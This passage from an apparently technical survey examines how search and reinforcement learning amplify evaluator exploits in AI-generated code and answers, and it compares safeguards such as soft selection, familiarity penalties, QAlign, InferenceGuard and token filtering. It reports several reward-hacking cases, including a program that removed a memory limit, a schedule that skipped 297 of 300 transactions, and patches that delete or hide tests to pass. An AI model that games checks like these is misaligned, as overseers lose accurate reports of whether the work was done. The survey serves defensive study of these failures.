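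They describe two cases. In one, a program had to distribute AI models among processors with limited memory. A full rewrite removed the variable that held the memory limit and made the program continue after the resulting error, so the limit no longer applied. In the other, a program had to plan cheap data transfers between cloud providers, and a rewrite cut the cost by 90% by leaving out some of the data. That task called for changes to a single function that finds routes. A system that accepted edits only to that function would have ruled out both kinds of change.

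Cheng and colleagues compare a limit on the number of changed lines with the KL penalties that some kinds of reinforcement learning use to keep each update small. Those penalties measure distance from the previous version of the model, much as an edit limit measures distance from the parent program. Neither keeps the total change small over many rounds, but a penalty for moving away from a fixed starting model can. A hundred edits of five lines each can replace a 500-line program. A small edit can also do great harm, since deleting one line may disable a check. The protection in the two cases came mainly from restricting where the model could edit, and Cheng and colleagues give no rates that would separate the effect of this restriction from that of edit size.

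They advise starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites when the search needs more variety. That makes sense for finding good programs, but it gives the model access to the constraints when genuine improvements have become hard to find.

### Does feedback beat resampling?

If drawing fresh candidates from the original prompt worked as well as feedback, a developer could drop feedback and keep the simpler bound. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. They gave each method $20 per problem and used models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family. One method was ShinkaEvolve, an open evolutionary system. Another drew programs independently from one prompt and kept the best. A third put earlier programs in later prompts, but chose them at random, regardless of score, from those that had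 run successfully.

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the random-feedback method did so on six. The table shows four of the problems. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and probably much larger.

| Problem (higher is better) | Independent sampling | Random feedback | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |
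| Total radius of 26 circles packed in a square | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |
| Smallest triangle among well-spread points | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |

Changes to the setup mattered more than the choice of method. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated one problem, all three methods improved their result from 0.3521 to 0.3482 (lower is better). Expert advice in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which reached a certain circle packing in all three runs with the advice but only one of three without it. The main comparison used one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, which is too few to tell which method is better on average.

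The random-feedback method is interesting for safety because the evaluator's scores do not decide which programs enter its prompts, even though the prompts change from round to round. A partial trick is no more likely to reach the next prompt than any other working program. This keeps the scores from steering the whole run toward a loophole, although earlier tricks can still spread by chance and the evaluator still picks the final winner.

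Feedback helped in other tests. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compared methods of writing programs that divide a mobile network's capacity, with 64 proposals per run and ten runs of each method. The evolutionary methods kept improving with more proposals, while prompting alone gained little after the first few. All the methods used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger one might need feedback less.

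*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found that the best way to divide a budget between more runs and longer runs varies with the task and the search method. The study ran three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 rounds each. On one task, with a tenth of the full budget, one method did best with four long runs and another with 36 short ones. In some cases, further rounds stopped helping after the first 40 or 60.

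The extra runs also turned up an exploit. One task asked for a schedule that would finish 300 database transactions quickly, but the evaluator never checked that the schedule included all of them. The winning program scheduled only three and scored 21,277, while the best program that scheduled all 300 scored 4,386. Only two of the 40 runs with that method found a shortcut this extreme. If 5% is the true rate, a developer who runs the search three times has a 14% chance of finding one, and a developer who runs it 40 times has an 87% chance. Independent runs keep each run's winners out of the others' prompts, but choosing the highest-scoring program from 40 runs would still select the exploit if any run found it.

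Whether feedback is worth its risk therefore depends on the task. Georgiev and colleagues judged in 2025 that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had found because the right combination of standard ideas took too much effort. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insight. Such constructions could still be hard to reach from the model's first prompt, because a combination of ten familiar ideas can be extremely improbable in a single sample. The assessment also offers little reassurance about harm, because skipping 297 transactions takes no mathematical insight.

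### Feeding winners back into the weights

A developer can also train the model on its winning candidates. Suppose this training makes the model reproduce its own best-of-10 results exactly. One sample from the new model is then equivalent to the best of 10 from the old one, and the best of 10 from the new model is equivalent to the best of 100 from the old one. After r rounds, one sample is equivalent to the best of 10^r from the original model. The table shows how this would change the probability of an exploit that starts at one in 10,000 and that the evaluator always ranks first.

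| Rounds of training | Equivalent search over the original model | Probability of the exploit in one sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One sample | 0.01% |
| 1 | Best-of-10 | 0.1% |
| 2 | Best-of-100 | 1% |
| 3 | Best-of-1,000 | 9.5% |
| 4 | Best-of-10,000 | 63% |
| 5 | Best-of-100,000 | over 99.99% |

A search with fixed weights would need 100,000 samples to reach the result in the last row. Needing so many samples keeps the search from moving very far, but repeated training on winning candidates removes that limit.

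Real training cannot follow the table exactly, because it learns only from outputs that turn up. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show how this works in a common method of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a program gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Leaving out a tiny constant, the training then weights answer i by

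$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ_r is its standard deviation. If every answer fails, every weight is zero and the question teaches the model nothing. But if one answer in a group of 16 succeeds, its weight is about 3.9, compared with 1 when half of the group succeeds. Training therefore ignores an exploit until the first time it appears in a group of failures, and then pushes hard toward it.

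### Can training reach what the model could not already sample?

Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or only makes rare successes common. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, and pass@k for a large k roughly indicates which questions it can solve at all.

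*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not explain this, because when the researchers read the original model's answers to the 25 hardest school-math questions it had solved, they found at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that training had mostly made existing lines of reasoning more likely.

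*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares models question by question before and after training. One trained model solved 48 questions that the original had failed in over a thousand attempts each, but failed 175 that the original had solved. Chance can determine whether a model solves a question it rarely gets right, but it would not easily produce such a lopsided result. On a graph-coloring task, training raised success with one attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, training raised success with one attempt from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the original model reached 40% and the trained one only 30%.

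Wu and colleagues point out that these experiments measure what is accessible in practice, since training cannot strictly add to a softmax model's support. Yue and colleagues similarly note that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of attempts. The disagreement is about answers that thousands of attempts would not find.

Most of the evidence for new abilities comes from tasks that combine skills. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model first learned separate functions, such as f and g. Reinforcement learning then taught it to compute f(g(x)), although it had never seen the functions combined, and to apply the skill in new settings. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports a related result for puzzles in which the model must combine several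 given numbers to make a target number. The trained model learned to use one pattern of calculation even though the researchers had removed that pattern, and everything built on it, from the training puzzles. The original model could produce the pattern, but very rarely for the right puzzle, even with 512 times the training budget.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found the opposite with chains of small algebra problems. After seeing examples of two-part chains, a model learned through reinforcement learning to solve chains of three to five parts. Without those examples it did not improve, although it could solve each part separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills usually failed when a problem required both, and training left their accuracy near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

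Qu suggests that the answer depends on what the model can do before training. If it sometimes produces complete solutions, training can make them more common. If it has the separate skills but never samples a complete solution, the reward gives it nothing to learn from, and a few worked examples that combine the skills may be enough to get training started. Qu found this pattern in three small models. The pattern accounts for much of the disagreement, but researchers would need to measure each model before training to find out whether it predicts results on harder tasks.

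The solutions fed back to a model can also come from another model. In Cai and colleagues' experiments with five models, ordinary training lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. They then added a stronger teacher's solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of each model's ability, followed by reinforcement learning. Three rounds of this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the original models. The new solutions originated with the teacher, so a claim about the original model's values would not cover them.

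Much longer training can go further without a teacher. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the researcher David Silver recalls how AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, rediscovered the corner openings that people had developed over centuries, then later dropped some of them for openings that no human knew. Silver attributes this to millions of "micro discoveries" that built on one another. Go has exact rules and a quick, reliable test of who won, so the example shows what feedback into the weights can do under ideal conditions, not what a typical training run does to a language model.

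### What the dispute means for confinement

If Yue and colleagues are right that training only amplifies what the model could already sample, a developer could draw thousands of samples from the original model on the training tasks and look for harmful outputs that training might amplify. This test would be useful, but it would not show that the trained model is about as safe as the original. The graph-coloring model's score rose from 12% to 96% without the model solving any question that the original could not. A harmful output could become more frequent just as steeply if the evaluator rewards it. The small gain in loopholes found by SocioHack's trained model is also compatible with Yue and colleagues' view, because the untrained model was already finding many of them.

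If training can teach new combinations of skills, sampling the original model is a weaker test of what the trained model will do. An agent might know how to move a test file and how to change a schedule, but almost never do both to hide a fault. Thousands of samples without that behavior would then provide little evidence about how the agent would act after being trained to raise the pass rate. The experiments on combining skills used correct mathematics rather than harmful plans, but the training method doesn't distinguish between the two when both earn the reward.

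Losing solutions that the model could find before training could also matter. If the model no longer finds any honest solution to a problem, any exploit among its samples will win a later search, even if exploits are rare. By contrast, an evaluator that reliably rejects harm would make harmful candidates rarer with each round. In both cases p has changed, so the developer has to measure it again on the trained model before using it in a bound.

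## Search methods that stay close to the proposer

Feedback and training move a search away from the distribution its developer tested. Other designs try to keep the results close to what the proposer usually writes. They select less strongly, penalize unfamiliar candidates, sample from a fixed target distribution, or limit the harm a search may accept.

### Selecting less

The simplest safeguard is best-of-n sampling with a small fixed n, or a quantilizer that picks at random from the top fraction of whole plans. Either one limits how much search can raise the probability of any whole plan, however flawed the evaluator is, but the right limit is hard to choose.

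*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* offers a method for this called HedgeTune. The developer scores a set of outputs twice, once with the evaluator and once with a trusted measure of true quality, such as a more expensive judge. HedgeTune then finds the n at which more samples stop improving true quality:

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

Here u is an output's rank by the evaluator's score, from 0 to 1, and r(u) is the true quality of outputs at that rank.

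In the version of the coding example where the faster test suite wins ties, the 1% of patches that delete tests outrank the 3% that repair the fault. If a repair is worth 1 and a failed patch 0, the best n depends on how bad a deletion is.

| Value of a deletion | Best n | Repairs | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 48% | 37% |
| −1 | 23 | 40% | 21% |
| −2 | 10 | 24% | 10% |

If a deletion is more than three times as bad as a repair is good, even a single sample does net harm on average. The quantilizer with the 4% cutoff described earlier picks three repairs for every deletion, which is still a better ratio than in any row of the table.

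HedgeTune finds the right number of samples, n, only if the trusted measure detects deletions and the calibration set contains some. A set of 100 patches has a 37% chance of containing none, and HedgeTune would then set n as high as possible.

The method also assumes that true quality has at most one turning point as n grows. The paper states this as a theorem for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose an evaluator ranks a few excellent patches (0.1%) first, then exploits (9.9%), then ordinary repairs (40%), and failures last. Best-of-n then returns a good patch, either excellent or ordinary, 40% of the time with one sample, 61% with three, 5% with 45, and 99% with 5,000. The assumption is safe if true quality rises and then falls as the score increases.

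Soft best-of-n keeps n fixed and weakens the selection instead. It picks among the n candidates at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with their scores. In one of the paper's experiments, the evaluator was wrong only about the top 5% of 60,000 responses. When n was about 50 or more, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n.

In a study of how faulty evaluators mislead robots, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried soft selection on simulated robot arms. A trained model proposes short sequences of movements, and a simulator predicts what each would do over the next five control steps. The robot carries out the sequence with the best combined score for safety and progress. This process repeats throughout the task. The researchers deliberately put errors into the simulator and ran each of 60 tasks ten times, with 75 candidates at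 every decision.

| Error in the simulator | Safe completion, highest score | Safe completion, best soft setting | Violations, highest score | Violations, best soft setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Soft selection helped a little in every case, but the gains were close to the margin of error. The best degree of softness depended on how the simulator was wrong, so a developer who doesn't know that would have trouble choosing it in advance. Weaker selection reduces the damage from an evaluator's mistakes but doesn't correct the mistakes, so their effects can still build up when the system selects at every step.

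### Marking down unfamiliar candidates

An evaluator is most likely to be wrong about outputs unlike those it learned from. Yu and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from each score, a method they call caution. They start with features that the reward model computes internally for each answer. A second, smaller network learns to predict these features from the proposer's own typical answers. Its predictions are good for familiar answers and poor for strange ones, so its error serves as the penalty:

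$$\tilde r(y)=\hat r(y)-\lambda\,\lVert P(y)-T(y)\rVert^2.$$

Here r̂ is the reward model's score, T(y) is the reward model's internal features, P(y) is the small network's prediction of those features, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The search then takes the candidate with the highest adjusted score. The pessimistic imitator described earlier applies similar caution to the proposer's probabilities, whereas this method does not change the proposer.

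The researchers trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school math problems, then tested it on GSM8K and two harder sets. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy with 512 samples.

| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
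| BigBench-Hard (difficult reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On the two harder sets, search worked best without the reward model, choosing the most familiar-looking answer. This is good evidence for staying close to the proposer when the evaluator is poor. But on GSM8K, combining familiarity with the reward model gave the highest accuracy, so the developer has to know how far to trust the evaluator.

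Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that was not in the required format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The method also depends on a small network with limited ability to predict features. A larger predictor matched the features more closely but lowered accuracy, apparently because it could also predict the features of unfamiliar answers.

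Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-n by a margin that grows with the number of samples. The proof applies to a simplified setting with a linear reward and several other strong assumptions, so it does not guarantee the same result for language models.

Caution addresses the evaluator's errors on unusual outputs, including the rare heavy-tail candidates that the evaluator hugely overrates. It offers little protection against harmful outputs that look ordinary. Deleting three tests is a short, simple edit, while the repair that nobody had thought of may be very unusual by the small network's measure, so the penalty could fall mostly on the repair.

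### Sampling from a fixed target

To avoid best-of-n's drift away from the proposer as n grows, Faria and Smith propose QAlign, which settles on a fixed distribution. The target is the one that KL-regularized training aims for, in which each output's base probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is its score and β sets the strength of the pull toward the proposer. QAlign samples from this distribution approximately, without changing the model's weights:

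1. The model writes an answer.
2. The program picks a random position in the answer, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program replaces the old answer y with the new answer y′ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y')-r(y)}{\beta}\right)\frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right\},$$

where |y| is the length of y. Otherwise it keeps the old answer.

4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3.

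A better answer of the same length always replaces the old one, and a worse one sometimes does. The length ratio corrects for the random choice of position. The method doesn't need the model's probabilities, so it can work with a closed model that will continue a partial answer. But each step depends on the one before, so the steps of a single chain can't run in parallel as best-of-n samples can.

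In the coding example, suppose that failed patches score 0.975, repairs score 1, and deletions score 1.001 because of a speed bonus. With β = 0.005, QAlign's target distribution contains 62% repairs, 25% deletions and 13% failed patches. Running QAlign for longer only brings the results closer to these shares. Best-of-500 would choose a deletion 99% of the time, because it picks the highest-scoring sample however small its lead. With QAlign, the share of deletions depends on the size of that lead. If the speed bonus were ten times as large, deletions would make up 67% of the target distribution.

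For scores between 0 and 1, no output becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely in a single draw as it is under the proposer, however long the chain runs. This limit applies to the whole answer, so it doesn't multiply across steps. It is about 148 when β = 0.2, but above 10⁸⁶ when β = 0.005, which is too large to offer any practical protection. A single badly overrated output can therefore still dominate the target distribution, although the chain may never find it.

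Faria and Smith tested QAlign on five benchmarks covering mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following, using an 8-billion-parameter model and 1,024 sampled answers per question.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.5% |
| Majority vote weighted by score | 59.2% |
| Plain majority vote | 62.3% |
| QAlign | 67.1% |

QAlign's final answer is the most common one in the chain (or, for open-ended tasks, the one most similar to the others), so its lead over best-of-n comes partly from voting. Plain majority voting is a fairer comparison, and QAlign leads it by about five points. With a reward model trained for school math, best-of-n was ahead of QAlign for a while before its accuracy started to fall.

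Voting also affects safety because it picks the most common answer nearly every time. An answer that makes up 60% of the chain can become almost certain to be chosen. This helps if that answer is right, but the limit on single draws no longer applies to the voted answer.

Two other methods have similar aims. Best-of-Poisson, from the paper that introduced HedgeTune, draws a random number of samples and keeps the best. If the program replaces scores with ranks, the resulting distribution is within 0.007 nats of a reweighted distribution with the same average score. Huang and colleagues use a penalty that grows with the square of the likelihood ratio, which makes an output's weight rise in proportion to its score rather than exponentially. They prove that this method's results do not get worse as n grows. Yu and colleagues consider it too conservative in practice because it rarely beats best-of-n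 with a well-chosen n.

These methods prevent the steady drift that comes with more samples. They don't distinguish a repair from a deletion that has the same score.

### Giving the search a safety budget

A developer who can measure harm separately can limit it during the search. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called InferenceGuard. Each response starts with a budget of 10. A cost model, trained to recognize harmful text, subtracts from the budget for harm as the response grows, and a response that uses it up receives a very large penalty.

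InferenceGuard is a form of beam search. The proposer extends 128 partial responses by 32 tokens at a time, and the program keeps the best quarter. A small network called a critic predicts whether each partial response will finish within budget and how useful it will be. If none looks safe, the search tries again and blocks the tokens it has already tried at each position. The proposer then has to use tokens it was unlikely to choose, so the method leaves the base distribution only when none of the proposer's earlier responses looked safe.

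The proof of "almost sure" safety assigns an infinite penalty to every response that exceeds the budget. A policy with any chance of exceeding the budget then has an infinite average penalty, so a policy with a finite average penalty exceeds it with probability zero. The theorem applies to an optimal policy, assuming that one with a finite average penalty exists. It doesn't show that a beam search with 128 candidates will find that policy, or that the cost model detects all harm.

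The results show the first gap. The table covers Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and Beaver-7B, which did. Usefulness is the average score from a reward model.

| Proposer and method | Responses within budget | Usefulness | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, one sample | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca, best-of-500 with the budget | 65.7% | 7.78 | 145 |
| Alpaca, InferenceGuard | 91.0% | 6.81 | 71 |
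| Beaver, one sample | 75.9% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Beaver, best-of-200 with the budget | 97.8% | 9.01 | 58 |
| Beaver, InferenceGuard | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

With Alpaca as the proposer, 9% of responses still exceeded the budget, while none did with Beaver, whose responses were also the most useful in the table. The safer proposer made the search safer and its responses more useful, which supports one part of the original argument.

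The second gap is harder to measure because the same cost model guided the search and graded the results. A score of 100% means that the results passed under this model, but another judge might have scored them lower. A high score can mean very little. Another method in the comparison, which chose tokens by the cost model's score, kept 98.4% of Beaver's responses within budget, but its usefulness score was only 0.01, and the examples of its output in the paper are nearly gibberish.

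Khattar and colleagues measured the effect of errors in a safety check. Their strictest rule discarded every candidate that the simulator predicted to be unsafe, then took the most promising of the rest. They applied this rule to the same saved decisions with different numbers of candidates, using noisy predictions of object positions. It chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 with 75 candidates. The simulator had predicted that all of these actions were safe, so no stricter use of its predictions could have removed them.

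A safety budget addresses one problem with long plans. It limits the total cost over the whole response, so harm that accumulates in small amounts eventually exceeds the limit. But this works only if the cost model detects each small harm. If an agent moves three tests to a "slow" folder and reschedules them, the cost model might assign no cost to any of those steps.

### Filtering single tokens

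Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, intervene at the level of tokens and try to change as little as possible. They train a small network to read the model's internal state and predict V, the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the model continues normally. Before accepting a token, the system checks the prediction that would follow from it. If V would fall below a threshold c, the system rejects the token and draws another. The remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities:

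$$\pi_c(y_t)=\frac{\pi(y_t)\,\mathbf 1\{V_t\ge c\}}{Z_c},$$

where π is the proposer's distribution for the next token and Z_c is the total probability of the tokens that pass. Of all the distributions that avoid the forbidden tokens, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the proposer. If the forbidden tokens have a total probability of 1%, the filter adds only about 0.01 nats at that step.

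The method's main guarantee limits unnecessary interference. For a prompt that the model answers safely with probability p, the share of safe answers that the filter would interrupt is at most

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If p is 99%, a threshold of 0.5 interrupts at most 1% of safe answers, and a threshold of 0.9 at most about 9%. These bounds require exact values of V. When a learned predictor estimates V, the researchers set c using a separate collection of safe answers, which again limits unnecessary interventions.

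With exact values of V, the filter would also prevent all harmful answers to any prompt whose p is at least c. V is either 0 or 1 for a finished answer, so a harmful ending could never pass, and at every earlier step at least one token would keep V high enough to pass. The harm that remains in practice therefore comes from errors in the predictor and from a fallback rule, which uses the token with the highest predicted safety when every token in a batch fails the check. No theorem limits how often a learned predictor lets harm through.

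On three sets of prompts, the filter raised the share of harmless answers from 84% to 93.5%, from 76% to 93.5%, and from 86% to 92.5%. When the researchers added random noise to the predictions, the shares fell by at most about nine points and stayed above those of the unfiltered model. The filtered answers also stayed closer to the original model's than the competing methods' answers did. But the same language model labeled the predictor's training data and judged the final answers, so this test, like InferenceGuard's, is not independent.

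The filter rejects candidates without favoring high scores, so it doesn't select for exploits, but it also doesn't help find a better patch. A developer could filter the proposer and then run best-of-n on the filtered model, which would lower p before selection multiplies it. With ten selections of four candidates each, even a thousandfold reduction in p would leave a net multiplier of about a thousand.

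None of these studies fed winning candidates back into the prompt. Doing so changes the prompt each round, so the whole run can move far from where it started even if each round stays close to the proposer. A safety check on every candidate and a limit on where the model may edit still apply in later rounds, but a check that fails to catch a trick once will probably miss later versions of it too.

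### What closeness costs

Suppose only one in 10,000 of the coding agent's patches repairs the fault, and the developer wants half of all searches to return a repair. Any method that achieves this makes repairs 5,000 times as likely and moves at least 3.9 nats from the proposer. A limit on likelihood ratios therefore has to allow a factor of 5,000. Under the same limit, a harmful patch with a probability of one in 100,000 could rise to 5%.

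A tighter limit would exclude both the harmful patch and the repair, so a search has to rely on its evaluator to tell them apart.

Huang and colleagues put a number on how good the evaluator has to be. They prove that for any method of choosing among a model's outputs, there are cases in which it falls short of the ideal by at least

$$\frac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

As before, C measures how rare the ideal answers are, and ε² is the evaluator's mean squared error on ordinary samples. For the hard repair, C is 10,000, so this minimum shortfall is below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 only if ε is below 0.004. If the ideal answers made up 1% of the samples, an ε of 0.04 would be enough. Finding answers a hundred times as rare therefore requires an ε one-tenth as large.

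These are worst cases, and an evaluator's mistakes may fall where they do little damage. Meeting the requirement is no guarantee either, since an evaluator with a small average error can still badly overrate a rare patch.

Distance from the proposer is much less dangerous when the evaluator is reliable. A proof checker can accept a very unusual proof because its check doesn't depend on how unusual the proof is. Khattar and colleagues saw a similar difference when they compared accurate and faulty simulators. In a task where a robot had to put away a frying pan, it almost never succeeded with noisy predictions, however many candidates it considered, but it succeeded in all ten runs with accurate predictions and enough candidates. Over all 60 tasks, going from one candidate to 75 cut the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5% with the accurate simulator, but only to 9.1% with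 the faulty ones. Some violations remained even with accurate predictions, because the simulator predicted only five steps ahead and the score allowed enough progress on the task to outweigh a correctly predicted violation.
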